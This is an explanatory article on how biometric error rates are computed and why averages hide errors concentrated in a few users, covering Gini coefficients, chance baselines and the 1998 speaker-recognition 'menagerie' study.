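# Biometric errors concentrated in a few users, and what average error rates leave out

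## How biometric error rates are calculated, and what an average cannot show

Biometric systems recognise people automatically by their bodies or behaviour, such as a fingerprint, face, iris, voice, or way of walking or typing. Phones use them to unlock, border agencies to compare travellers with their passports, and employers to control doors. *Introduction and Fundamental Concepts*, the opening chapter of a scientific advisory report from the US National Academies, states that a biometric system measures similarity, not identity, and that some level of error always remains.

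Testers usually summarize a biometric system's errors as one or two averages. Since 1998, however, researchers studying different biometric traits have reported that a minority of users accounts for a disproportionate share of the errors. An average failure rate of 1% may mean that everyone has to try again now and then, or that a few people are rejected every time.

### From enrolment to decision

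When a person enrols, the system captures one or more samples, extracts the features it needs and stores them as a template. When the person later presents a new sample, the system compares it with the template and computes a similarity score. In an example from *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer by the US standards institute NIST, a phone unlocks when the score exceeds a set value, called the threshold.

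Samples from the same finger vary because, for example, the finger lands at a different angle or the skin is dry, and samples from two different people are sometimes very similar. The similarity scores of same-person comparisons therefore overlap with those of different-person comparisons, and no threshold separates them cleanly. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more rightful users, and lowering it does the reverse. Testers show this with a detection error trade-off curve, which plots one error rate against the other, with one point for each threshold.

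### The error rates

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between samples of different people that it wrongly accepts. Neither rate means much without the other, since a system that rejects every comparison has an FMR of zero but an FNMR of 100%.

The FMR and FNMR describe single comparisons. A user at a door may get several tries, so testers measure the final outcome with the false reject rate (FRR) and the false accept rate (FAR). The current international testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines these as the proportions of true claims wrongly rejected and false claims wrongly accepted over whole transactions. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield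 and Wayman, 2002), a British testing guide, shows how far the two pairs of rates can differ. If a door allows three tries, an impostor needs only one false match, so an FMR of 1 in 10,000 becomes an FAR of roughly 3 in 10,000. A rightful user is falsely rejected only after failing all three tries. The FRR also includes attempts in which the sensor captures nothing usable. With a capture failure rate of 2% and an FNMR of 1%, a single-attempt system has an FRR of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or just under 3%.

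The words "accept" and "reject" can be misleading. In a system that searches for people enrolling twice, for example to claim a benefit under two names, a false match leads to the wrongful rejection of an honest applicant. Unless otherwise stated, everything below concerns the more common case of verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system checks it.

Two other measures combine the two error rates into one number. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions* (2024) defines it with FMR and FNMR, while other works use FAR and FRR. The half total error rate (HTER) is the mean of FAR and FRR at a threshold chosen beforehand. *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (2021) describes an evaluation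 in which participants set their thresholds where FAR equalled FRR on development data, then had to use those thresholds on the evaluation data. A participant whose threshold gave an FAR of 1% and an FRR of 5% on the evaluation data would get an HTER of 3%, even if a better threshold would have brought both errors down to 2%. The HTER is the more realistic measure because operators have to set the threshold before they know who will use the system.

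### Averaging over people and averaging over attempts

Each of these rates is an average, and there are two ways to take it. Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems*, give every user u a rate of their own, FRR_u, the probability that the system rejects u when u truthfully claims to be u. The system's rate is then the mean over all n users:

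FRR = (FRR_1 + FRR_2 + … + FRR_n) / n

They do the same for the FAR. (They work with distances instead of similarities, so their system accepts a sample when its score falls below the threshold. Nothing else changes.)

The alternative is to pool all comparisons, count the errors and divide by the total. If user i makes m_i attempts and fails a_i of them, the pooled rate is

(a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) / (m_1 + m_2 + … + m_n)

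which is also a mean of the per-user error rates, but one in which each person's weight is their share of the attempts. When everyone makes the same number of attempts, the two results are identical. Otherwise they can differ a good deal. Suppose a commuter uses a gate 90 times in a month and it wrongly rejects her 9 times, a rate of 10%, while a visitor uses it 10 times and fails 5 times, a rate of 50%. The mean of the two rates is 30%. The pooled rate is 14 failures in 100 attempts, or 14%. Now give the commuter the 50% rate and the visitor the 10% rate: the mean is still 30%, and the pooled rate jumps to 46%.

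Mansfield and Wayman prefer the average over users, because an average over attempts gives more weight to heavy users and to people who need several tries. Suppose 99 of 100 people always succeed on the first try, one always fails, and the system allows three tries. The 99 make one attempt each and the other person makes three, so the error rate over attempts is 3 in 102, nearly 3%, although only 1% of the people have any difficulty. For tests of systems in real use, the guide suggests balancing how often volunteers take part, so that a small group of frequent users does not dominate the results.

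When volunteers make unequal numbers of attempts, the same guide uses the pooled formula. The statistician Michael Schuckers, in *Distribution-Free Statistical Methods for Biometric Performance Evaluation*, also defines the FNMR as all errors divided by all decisions, and NIST computes the miss rate of face recognition searches by dividing misses by searches. Readers need to know how many samples each person supplied before taking a published rate as that of a typical user.

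### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Researchers group users by their part in a system's errors, using four names that come from work on voice recognition. Sheep are the people a system handles well, and they make up most of the population. Goats are people the system often fails to recognise, which raises the FNMR. Lambs are people whose templates strangers match unusually often, and wolves are people whose samples match strangers' templates unusually often. Both raise the FMR. *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) gave the four types their standard definitions, which face researchers also use, as in *How Unique Is a Face* (2021). Doddington and colleagues thought it unlikely that speakers fall into separate classes, and expected a continuum in which everyone is more or less goatish, lambish or wolfish.

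The difference between a lamb and a wolf is clearest on a grid where each person has a row for the samples they present and a column for the template they enrolled. Each cell shows how many of the row person's samples falsely matched the column person's template. Mansfield and Wayman tally false matches this way when they estimate the uncertainty of the FMR. A person whose column has a large total is a lamb, and a person whose row has a large total is a wolf. The overall FMR is the total for the whole grid divided by the number of comparisons, so the same number of false matches gives the same FMR whether they are spread across the grid or concentrated in one column.

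### Two systems that each fail 1% of the time

Two systems, each used by a million people, can both have a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. In the even system, each attempt has a 1% chance of failing, regardless of who makes it or how earlier attempts went. In the uneven system, 1% of people always fail and everyone else always succeeds.

After one attempt, the two systems look the same because each has turned away about 10,000 people. The difference appears when those people try again. In the even system, where everyone has the same 1% chance of failing, about 100 of them fail a second time, which leaves 0.01% of the population locked out. In the uneven system, all 10,000 fail again, and they will fail however often they try. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. In one intermediate case, 5% of people fail one attempt in five and the rest never fail.

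| People locked out, per million | After one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fails 1% of attempts | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 5% of people fail 20% of attempts | 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 1% of people always fail | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If each person's attempts are independent given that person's own failure rate, the share of people who fail twice is the mean of the squared per-user rates, which equals the square of the average rate plus the variance of the rates across users. Here the square of the average is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The variance cannot be calculated from the average, and in the uneven system it is 0.0099, ninety-nine times as large as the squared average.

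Statisticians express the same quantity as a correlation. Atkinson and Schuckers (2004), in *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates*, treat one person's attempts as correlated and test their method on simulated data in which the failure rate varies from person to person. Schuckers writes the correlation between two decisions on the same person as ρ, which is 0 in the even system, 1 in the uneven one, and about 0.19 in the middle row of the table. The calculation behind many retry policies, in which two tries turn 1% into 0.01%, therefore assumes that ρ is zero.

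Repeated attempts can fail for the same reason. Greg Fiumara, who runs fingerprint evaluations at NIST and wrote *A Tale of Two Errors*, describes coming home through a US airport where the kiosks had switched from fingerprints to faces. One kiosk after another rejected him until he tried one in a corner, where he could better block the light reflecting off his shaved head. His failures came from the combination of his head and the lighting, so trying again under the same lights did not help. This episode does not show whether the problem would follow him to another day and another sensor. Error that does is called persistent error, as opposed to error from one bad capture.

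A test that estimates the average error rate very well can still fail to distinguish these systems. According to Mansfield and Wayman, if cost were no object, the ideal test would have many volunteers, each making a single transaction. This design gives the most precise average for a given number of attempts. But it would return 1% for all three rows of the table, because each volunteer is tested only once.

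### Where the false matches fall

The false match rate (FMR), which measures how often a system mistakes one person for another, is also an average. A common target is 1 in 10,000. NIST gives this as an example of a sensible setting for a phone, and Biometric Update's news report *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a revision of US guidelines that tightened the required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

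Suppose that 1% of users are lambs, meaning users who are easy to impersonate, with a false match rate of 1 in 200, and that everyone else has a rate of about 1 in 20,000. The lambs contribute 0.01 × 1/200, or 0.00005, to the average, and the others contribute 0.99 × 1/20,000, which is also about 0.00005. The average is therefore about 1 in 10,000. The system meets a target of 1 in 10,000, even though about half of all false matches involve the 1% of users who are lambs.

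For a person with such a template, the published figure is too low by a factor of fifty. If 100 strangers each try a phone once, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets in is about 39% for a lamb's phone and about 0.5% for any other user's.

Operators can also see this effect when they search a whole database. A search compares one sample with every template, and *A Framework for the Security and Privacy of Biometric System Constructions* notes that one can extrapolate a search's error rates from those of single comparisons by assuming that errors on different templates are independent. With 10,000 templates and the rates just given, a search on a person who is not in the database produces one false match on average. Over many searches, half of the false matches point to the same 100 people. If the database is a watch list, those people may bear the consequences.

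An attacker also has no reason to behave like the average stranger. The FAR is calculated as if an impostor simply presents his own finger or face. Inuma and colleagues call this assumption far from reality and instead use the wolf attack probability, the highest chance that any one sample, including an artificial one, will match a randomly chosen user's template. It is a maximum, whereas the FAR is a mean. If 1% of people were wolves who matched strangers 1 time in 200, the FAR could still be 1 in 10,000, but the wolf attack probability would be at least fifty times higher. Nobody can test every possible sample, so the wolf attack probability is hard to measure, but it is what a defender needs to know.

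### What the average is good for

The average is still useful. In *Measuring Verification Device Error Rates*, Watson, Johnstone and Driscoll (1987) recognized that error rates differ from person to person. They compared users to a crate of biased coins, each with its own chance of landing on the wrong side, but held that most security applications need only the average of those chances. This is often true for the people who run a system.

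An office with 50,000 staff who each enter once a day should expect 500 false rejections a day at an FNMR of 1%, and can staff its help desk accordingly. This holds for both the even and the uneven system, because the expected total is the sum of each person's expected errors. Over a five-day week, however, about 2,450 people will visit the desk at least once in the even system, where everyone has a 1% chance of rejection, but only 500 will in the uneven system, where the same people are rejected every day. The pooled rate is the better average for planning the desk's workload, provided that the mix of frequent and infrequent users in the test resembles the mix in the office, because the workload depends on the total number of failed attempts.

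Average error rates also help in judging whether a rejection is justified, as long as the share of attempts made by impostors is known. Laboratory tests cannot supply that share. The National Academies committee imagines a dormitory whose system has an FMR and an FNMR of 0.1% each. If only residents try the door, 1,000 attempts produce one rejection, and it is a mistake. If one of the 1,000 attempts comes from an outsider, there are two rejections, and one is justified. If ten come from outsiders, ten of the eleven rejections are justified.

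The average is also a natural way to choose between products. NIST ranks iris recognition systems by their miss rate when searching a database of 500,000 people, with each system's threshold set so that 1% of searches for people not in the database return a false hit. A buyer who wants the fewest misses overall needs little more than this ranking.

Differences between people also make the average itself uncertain. Schuckers gives an example in which one matcher has an FNMR of 0.86% on one group of people and 2.14% on another. Each rate is based on 312 decisions, but those decisions came from only 26 people per group. When he resampled the people instead of the individual decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.8 to +1.7 percentage points, so we can't tell from these data which group the matcher works better for.

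## How to measure whether a few users cause most of the errors

Most papers on behavioural biometrics, which recognise people by how they type, walk or swipe, report only the mean of each error rate, according to *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*. To find out whose attempts failed, a tester has to look at the individual attempts. Testers can usually break down the data behind the mean by user, provided that they recorded who made each attempt.

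### Worst-quintile analysis

Worst-quintile analysis looks at the fifth of users with the highest error rates. The tester computes each user's error rate, sorts the users by it, averages the rates within each fifth, and divides the worst fifth's errors by the total. Karim, Balagani and colleagues (2018) analyzed 736 typists this way in *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users*.

Suppose ten users each make 100 attempts, and their error counts, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 10. That is 20 errors in 1,000 attempts, an average error rate of 2%. If the users are paired in that order, the pairs have error rates of 0%, 0%, 1%, 1.5% and 7.5%. The last pair, the worst fifth of users, made 15 of the 20 errors, or 75%. If all users had made the same number of errors, that pair would have made 20% of them.

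When people make unequal numbers of attempts, the tester still ranks them by error rate, so a single failure in two attempts will put someone in the worst fifth. For false matches, the tester also has to choose whether to rank templates to find lambs or rank the people who present samples to find wolves.

The choice of a fifth is only a convention, and it can hide how concentrated the errors are. The worst fifth's share of errors is 100% whether 1% or 20% of users make them all.

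### The cumulative error curve and the Gini coefficient

With a Lorenz curve, which economists use for incomes, the tester doesn't have to choose a cut-off. The tester sorts the users from fewest errors to most and plots the share of all errors made by the users up to each point. In the ten-user example, the best 40% of users have no errors, the best 50% have 5% of all errors, the best 80% have 25%, and the best 90% have 50%. Since the best 80% have 25% of the errors, the worst 20% have the other 75%. If all users had the same number of errors, the curve would be a straight diagonal.

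The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. With the users' errors sorted as x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ … ≤ x_n, it is

G = 2 × (1·x_1 + 2·x_2 + … + n·x_n) / (n × (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)) − (n + 1)/n

In the example the weighted sum is 5 + 6 + 7 + 16 + 45 + 100 = 179, so G = 358/200 − 1.1 = 0.69. G also equals the average absolute difference in errors over all ordered pairs of users, including each user paired with themselves, divided by twice the mean number of errors per user. Here that is 2.76 / 4 = 0.69.

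With ten users, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.9, even if one user makes every error. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) therefore multiply it by n/(n − 1) in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, which raises 0.69 to 0.77 for ten users. The correction makes little difference in a study with hundreds of users. They apply the coefficient to demographic groups and warn that the grouping affects the result. Error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups give a corrected coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two groups gives counts of 10 and 10 and a coefficient of 0. A coefficient computed over a handful of groups therefore doesn't show how errors are spread across individuals.

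Eberz's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2018), compares the Gini coefficient with several alternatives. Using the highest error rate of any user puts large studies at a disadvantage, since a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme case. The standard deviation does not distinguish a few extreme users from many moderately bad ones. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, separates these cases better, but reporting it alongside the standard deviation gives two numbers and no obvious way to rank systems by them. Eberz recommends publishing the Gini coefficient with the mean error rates. Some later work has adopted this practice, including *SoK* (2025), a review of systems that recognise people by the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals.

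Very different distributions of errors can have nearly the same Gini coefficient, so it is worth plotting the Lorenz curve as well. If 50 of 100 users share all the errors equally and the other 50 make none, the coefficient is 0.5. It is also about 0.5 if one user makes half of the errors and the other 99 share the rest equally. The worst fifth of users make 40% of the errors in the first case and about 60% in the second, and an operator would respond to the two cases very differently.

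### The biometric menagerie index

Error counts discard most of what a test records. A similarity score that clears the threshold by a hair counts the same as one that clears it easily. The names sheep, goats, lambs and wolves earned the subject the nickname "biometric menagerie", and Poh and Kittler (2009), in *A Biometric Menagerie Index for Characterising Template/Model-Specific Variation*, proposed an index that uses the scores themselves. They divide the variance between users by the expected total variance:

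index = variance between users / expected total variance

Suppose one user's same-person scores are 78, 80 and 82, another's are 68, 70 and 72, and a third's are 58, 60 and 62. The variance of the users' means (80, 70 and 60) is 66.7, and the variance of all nine scores is 69.3. The index is the ratio of the two, 0.96, so nearly all the variation is between users. If all three users had scores of 68, 70 and 72, the index would be 0. The index resembles the correlation ρ that Schuckers uses for repeated decisions on one person, but it is calculated from scores.

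The index lies between 0 and 1, and shifting or rescaling all the scores does not change it, so it can be used to compare matchers with different scoring scales. On XM2VTS, a benchmark set of scores, Poh and Kittler found that the index was generally higher for same-person scores than for impostor scores. Two algorithms working on the same biometric data could also have very different index values. The index therefore depends on the system as much as on its users, and a person who is hard for one algorithm may be easy for another.

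The index uses every score, so it works even when a test produces hardly any errors, but it does not measure how concentrated the errors are. The three users above have an index of 0.96, but with a threshold of 50 the system never rejects any of them. Errors can also be concentrated in one user when the variance between users is zero. Suppose every user averages 70, but one has scores of 50, 70 and 90 while the others never score below 55. With a threshold of 55, the system rejects only that user.

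### How much concentration chance produces

Even if a system is equally likely to make an error for every user, the fifth of users with the most errors will have more than a fifth of the total, because some users are unlucky. Criminologists have studied this problem closely because they also count rare events across many units, such as crimes on street segments. *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (Prieto Curiel, 2019) illustrates it with a fair die. Six rolls show all six faces less than 2% of the time; otherwise, some face repeats and another never appears. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) gives the example of New York, which has about 120,000 street segments and about 300 homicides a year. Even if no two homicides occurred on the same segment, 0.25% of the segments would account for all of them.

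The same reasoning gives a baseline for biometrics, which is how concentrated errors would be by chance if every user had the same true error rate. Suppose that rate is 1% and attempts are independent.

If each user makes 10 independent attempts with a 1% chance of error on each, the probability of a user having no errors is 0.99^10, or 0.904. About 10% of users therefore account for all the errors. The worst fifth of users has 100% of the errors and the Gini coefficient is 0.91, even though every user has the same underlying error rate.

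If each user makes 100 attempts, the expected number of errors per user, m, is 1. The Poisson distribution, the standard approximation for counts of rare independent events, gives the probability that a user has exactly k errors:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 1, out of every 1,000 users:

| Errors per user | Users | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
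| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 | 15 | 61 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 19 |

The worst fifth is 200 people. It contains the 80 users with three or more errors, who have 264 errors in total, and 120 of the users with two errors, who have 240. Together they have 504 of the 1,000 errors, or about 50%.

The Gini coefficient can be computed from the same distribution. If F(k) is the share of users with k errors or fewer, then G is the sum of F(k) × (1 − F(k)) over all k, divided by m, the mean number of errors per user. The first five terms are 0.233, 0.194, 0.074, 0.019 and 0.004, and the rest are negligible, so G is about 0.52.

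With 1,000 attempts each, users average ten errors, and luck matters much less.

| Attempts per user | Expected errors per user | Worst fifth's share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 29% | 0.18 |
| No chance variation | – | 20% | 0 |

When m is about 10 or more, the error counts roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √m. The worst fifth of users then averages about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so its share of the errors is about 20% + 28%/√m. The Gini coefficient is about 0.56/√m. Both depend on the expected number of errors rather than the number of attempts, so 200 attempts at an error rate of 5% give about the same baseline as 1,000 attempts at 1%.

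Measured concentration goes up when a system improves. If a new version cuts every user's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, a test with 100 attempts per user will show the Gini coefficient rising from 0.52 to 0.91, even though all users still have the same error rate. Prieto Curiel found the same in 10,000 simulated cities where every resident had the same risk of crime. The rarer the crime, the higher the Gini coefficient and the larger the share that fell on the most victimized 10%. Raising a system's threshold also increases the measured concentration of false matches, because it makes them rarer.

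One of Eberz's arguments for the coefficient is that it depends neither on the average error nor on the number of samples. That is true of the users' real error rates, since doubling every rate leaves the coefficient unchanged. But testers only have estimates of those rates, and the coefficient calculated from those estimates depends on both.

### Comparing a result with the baseline

A tester can use simulation to check whether errors are more concentrated than chance would produce. Chalfin and colleagues do this for crime by assigning each actual crime to a random street segment and comparing the real concentration with the simulated one. In a biometric test, the tester can assign the observed errors to attempts at random, giving every attempt the same chance of receiving one. This also allows for some users making more attempts than others.

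The ten users in the example average two errors each. In a large population where everyone had the same 2% error rate, the worst fifth of users would still have about 41% of the errors by chance, and the Gini coefficient would be about 0.39. In the example, the worst fifth has 75% of the errors and the Gini coefficient is 0.77 (with the small-sample correction). If the 20 errors were assigned to users at random, some user would get ten or more of them less than once in 10,000 tries. So either the users differ in how often they cause errors, or one of them had a temporary problem.

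Leaving out users who had no errors, as some criminologists have proposed for streets without crime, reduces the overestimate of concentration but does not eliminate it. In the 100-attempt case, it removes 368 of the 1,000 users and lowers the worst fifth's share of errors from 50% to about 36%, still far above 20%, even though the system treats everyone alike. Chalfin and colleagues found that the method usually leaves a substantial overestimate. Prieto Curiel compares it to declaring that South Africa has achieved income equality after counting only its richest 10%.

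Another approach is to model the hidden rates behind the counts. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues do this for crime in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*. They assume that each place has its own true rate, that the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities), and that chance then produces the counts. They fit this model to the counts and compute the Gini coefficient of the fitted rates, not of the counts. In a simulation with 1,000 places, where the top 5% had a true share of about 22%, the ordinary estimate was always too high and needed several thousand events to get close, while the model came close with a few hundred. For Chicago homicides in a single year, the model's estimate of concentration was less than half the usual one.

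The result depends on the assumed distribution, however. Prieto Curiel found the gamma method unstable when events were very rare, and preferred a method he had developed with Steven Bishop, which assumes a few groups, each with its own rate. Mohler and colleagues found that the gamma model fitted Chicago's homicides better. The grouped model may fit better for a biometric system in which a few users fail constantly and most almost never do, but nobody can tell before looking at the data.

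### Ranking on one half of the data and counting on the other

A simpler method, which needs no model, is to pick the worst fifth of users from one set of attempts and count their errors in another. Using the same errors for both steps raises the chance baseline above 20%, because some users are in the worst fifth only through bad luck, and the errors that put them there are counted in the group's share. In the 100-attempt case, the worst fifth averaged 2.5 errors each, but every member had a true error rate of 1%. In another 100 attempts they would average one error each, like everyone else, and their share would fall to 20%.

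To keep luck from exaggerating the concentration, each person's attempts can be divided into two halves, with one half used to rank the users and the other to count their errors. Luck in one half does not carry over to the other. If all users have the same true error rate, the fifth ranked worst on the first half will therefore have an expected share of exactly 20% of the errors in the second, however few attempts there are. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. *Measuring Crime Concentration across Cities of Varying Sizes* (Hipp and Kim, 2017) introduced a version of this method for crime. As Chalfin and colleagues describe it, Hipp and Kim pick out the 5% of street segments with the most crimes in one year and compute those segments' share of crimes in the next.

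Chalfin and colleagues object that this method measures something other than concentration, as Hipp and Kim themselves acknowledge. Crime could be highly concentrated every year, but on different streets each time, and the method would show little concentration. Levin, Rosenfeld and Deckard (2017), in *The Law of Crime Concentration*, accordingly ask separately whether the level of concentration is stable and whether the same places stay at the top. For biometrics, a measure that ignores temporary concentration is the right one for finding people who need help, because a user whom a system rejects every day needs another way in, whereas a user who had one bad morning does not.

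### Persistent errors and bad captures

A split-half test is better at separating persistent error from bad captures when the two halves come from different days. Suppose a user arrives on Monday with wet hands and fails ten attempts in a row. If the tester splits the attempts into odd- and even-numbered halves, each half gets five of the failures, and the user looks persistently difficult. If one half comes from Monday and the other from Thursday, all ten failures fall in the Monday half, and the user has no more trouble than anyone else on Thursday.

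When a test compares stored images, the tester should split each person's images into two halves, rather than the comparisons. Ten images of one person make 45 possible pairs, and one blurred image is in nine of them. If those nine comparisons fail and the others succeed, the person's false non-match rate (FNMR) is 20%, all because of one bad image. A random split of the 45 comparisons will almost always put some failures in both halves. If the images are split five and five, each half has ten comparisons, and the blurred image causes four failures in one half and none in the other.

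For the same reason, a result above the chance baseline does not prove that some people are persistently difficult. The baseline assumes independent attempts, and a run of failures from one bad session violates that assumption just as a real difference between people does. Eberz calls errors concentrated on a few users "systematic errors" and suggests that, for false rejections, they may reflect erratic behaviour or a badly calibrated sensor. Either problem could be limited to one session.

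A faulty enrolment is harder to detect. If the sensor was badly calibrated when a user enrolled, the system compares every later sample with the same poor template, so the user will keep failing on different days. Enrolling again might fix this. To tell whether the person or the template is the problem, a tester has to enrol people twice and check whether those who fail against one template also fail against the other.

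### How many attempts per person a study needs

The two counting methods err in opposite directions when data are scarce. Suppose 10% of users have a true error rate of 5.5% and the other 90% have a rate of 0.5%. The average is again 1%, and the worst fifth's true share of the errors is 60%. The table shows roughly what a large test would report if all attempts were independent.

| Attempts per user | Ranked and counted on the same data | Ranked on one half, counted on the other |
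|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 28% |
| 100 | 75% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 60% |

Identifying the worst users and counting their errors on the same data overstates their share of errors because some of them were just unlucky. The split-half test understates it because many difficult users happen not to fail in a short first half. So with ten attempts per user, a split-half result near 20% is weak evidence that errors do not persist, but a result well above 20% in a large study is good evidence that they do.

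As a rough rule, if users are ranked and their errors counted on the same data, the worst fifth's share of errors becomes informative at about ten expected errors per person. At that point, chance alone would give the worst fifth 29% of the errors. Reaching it takes 1,000 attempts per person at an error rate of 1%, or 200 at 5%. A split-half test gives a usable but somewhat low figure with about one expected error per person. Few tests come close to either number of expected errors. The revision history of the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which an industry association certifies biometric products, records a 2017 draft in which each test subject made five genuine attempts at verification and the required false reject rate was 3%. At exactly that rate, about 14% of the subjects would have all the errors even if every subject were equally likely to be rejected.

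Measuring how unevenly false matches are spread across users takes far more data than doing the same for false non-matches. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, comparing each template with samples from 1,000 strangers produces an average of 0.1 false matches per template, so about 10% of templates would account for all the false matches even if every template were equally prone to them. Getting an average of 10 false matches per template would require 100,000 strangers. Taking many samples from each of fewer strangers doesn't solve this, because samples from the same person tend to give the same result.

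Testing more people can partly make up for fewer attempts per person if the question is whether the same people keep failing, not who they are. Suppose 10,000 people each make one attempt on each of two days, and 100 of them fail on the first day. About one of the 100 will fail again if everyone has the same 1% error rate, but about 20 will if all the errors come from 500 people who each fail one attempt in five. Two attempts per person are enough to tell these cases apart, but not to identify most of the 500.

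## Voices: the 1998 study that named the hard-to-recognise users

Few tests record enough errors per person to show who keeps failing, so Doddington and colleagues used similarity scores to look for goats, lambs and wolves among telephone speakers.

Speech researchers had talked of sheep and goats for years without studying them much. Tests on data from NIST's 1997 speaker recognition evaluation gave them a practical reason to start. Different random selections of speakers changed the false match rate (FMR) by a factor of nine while the false non-match rate (FNMR) stayed fixed, so two laboratories with the same system could report very different results just because they had drawn different speakers.

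### The speakers and the trials

NIST's evaluations compare speaker recognition systems on the same recordings. The 1998 round used telephone speech from 250 men and 250 women, and 12 sites took part. Each system built a model of each speaker's voice from training recordings, then used that model as the template for scoring test recordings.

Doddington and colleagues kept only part of this material, to remove differences that had nothing to do with the speakers. They used only female speakers, templates built from two recording sessions, and 30-second test recordings made from a different phone number than the training calls. They also kept only calls from handsets with electret microphones. Some handsets of the time had carbon-button microphones, and in its 1998 plan, NIST called handset variation a formidable challenge.

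This left 535 same-speaker trials from 154 women, about three and a half each, which is far too few to estimate any one woman's error rate. It also left 4,763 different-speaker trials, because the official evaluation had scored each test recording against only ten templates. To get enough data on lambs and wolves, MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran its system again and scored every test recording against every template, which produced 399,462 different-speaker trials. The main results therefore come from one system, though Doddington and colleagues expected them to hold more widely because most sites used a similar one.

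### A null hypothesis for each animal

For each animal, they started from the hypothesis that speakers do not differ and checked whether the scores contradicted it.

| Animal | Scores examined | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Goats | Each speaker against her own template | The distribution of scores is the same for every speaker |
| Lambs | Other people's recordings against each template | The distribution is the same for every template |
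| Wolves | Each speaker's recordings against other people's templates | The distribution is the same whoever is speaking |

The function f(s | j, k) is the distribution of the score s when the system compares speaker j's recordings with speaker k's template. The goat hypothesis is that f(s | k, k) does not depend on k. When j and k are different people, the lamb hypothesis is that f(s | j, k) does not depend on k, and the wolf hypothesis is that it does not depend on j. In a grid with speakers as rows and templates as columns, goats appear as unusual entries on the diagonal, lambs as unusual columns and wolves as unusual rows.

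The researchers used three statistical tests. The F-test compares the differences between speakers' mean scores with the variation within each speaker's scores. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but whether they do depends on the system, so the researchers also used the Kruskal-Wallis test. This ranks all the scores and checks whether some speakers have more high or low ranks than chance would explain. For goats, they limited this test to the 39 women with at least five test recordings.

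Lambs and wolves need more care, because a score between two people depends on both of them. A template may have high scores because it is easy to match or because it happened to be compared with several wolves. To look for lambs, the Durbin test ranks the templates separately for each speaker and then adds up each template's ranks. A wolf raises the scores of all the templates she is compared with but has little effect on their order. To look for wolves, the test ranks the speakers for each template instead. Doddington and colleagues applied it to the 219 women who had both a template and test recordings.

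### What the tests found

Tests on the scores rejected all three null hypotheses at the 1% significance level. Speakers differed in how well they matched themselves, how easily others matched them, and how easily they matched others.

To identify the goats, Doddington and colleagues plotted each woman's mean score against her own template and marked the range that would contain 95% of the means if speakers did not differ. They classed the women below this range as goats, though about one speaker in 40 would fall there by chance. For lambs, they plotted the highest score any impostor achieved against each template. One template gave an impostor a very high score, but the rest showed no separate group of lambs. This fits their view that speakers were more likely to vary along a continuum than to fall into distinct classes.

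With nearly 400,000 trials, a test will detect even small differences between people. The results for lambs and wolves therefore establish that the differences exist, but give little indication of their size.

Lambs were slightly more likely than other women to be wolves. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.26, so a woman's rank as a lamb accounts for only about 7% of the variation in her rank as a wolf. Doddington and colleagues found no apparent correlation between either ranking and the goat ranking, but they could check only the 39 women in the goat test. In a group that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could have missed a link as strong as the one between lambs and wolves.

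They also plotted how five of the evaluated systems ranked the 39 women, which bears on whether the same speakers are goats for every system. But they did not report a measure of how well the rankings agreed.

### The 25% of speakers with 75% of the misses

The study's most quoted finding is that the most goat-like 25% of the 39 women contributed 75% of the false non-matches, which speaker researchers call misses. Doddington and colleagues ranked the women by how goat-like they were and set the threshold where the FMR was 10% and the FNMR was 1%.

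The 1998 paper does not give the number of misses, but its other figures set limits. Each of the 39 women had at least five test recordings, so together they had at least 39 × 5 = 195 same-speaker trials. The other 115 women had at least one trial each, so the 39 had at most 535 − 115 = 420. A miss rate of 1% would therefore give between two and four misses. Of these totals, only four can be split 75 to 25, so the finding probably means that about ten women had three misses between them and the other 29 had one. If the 1% refers to all 535 trials, there were about five misses among all 154 women.

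Four misses prove very little. If all 39 women had the same true miss rate, ten picked at random would have at least three of the four misses about 5% of the time. But these ten were picked by ranking the same scores that determined the misses, so they would have most of the misses by luck much more often than that.

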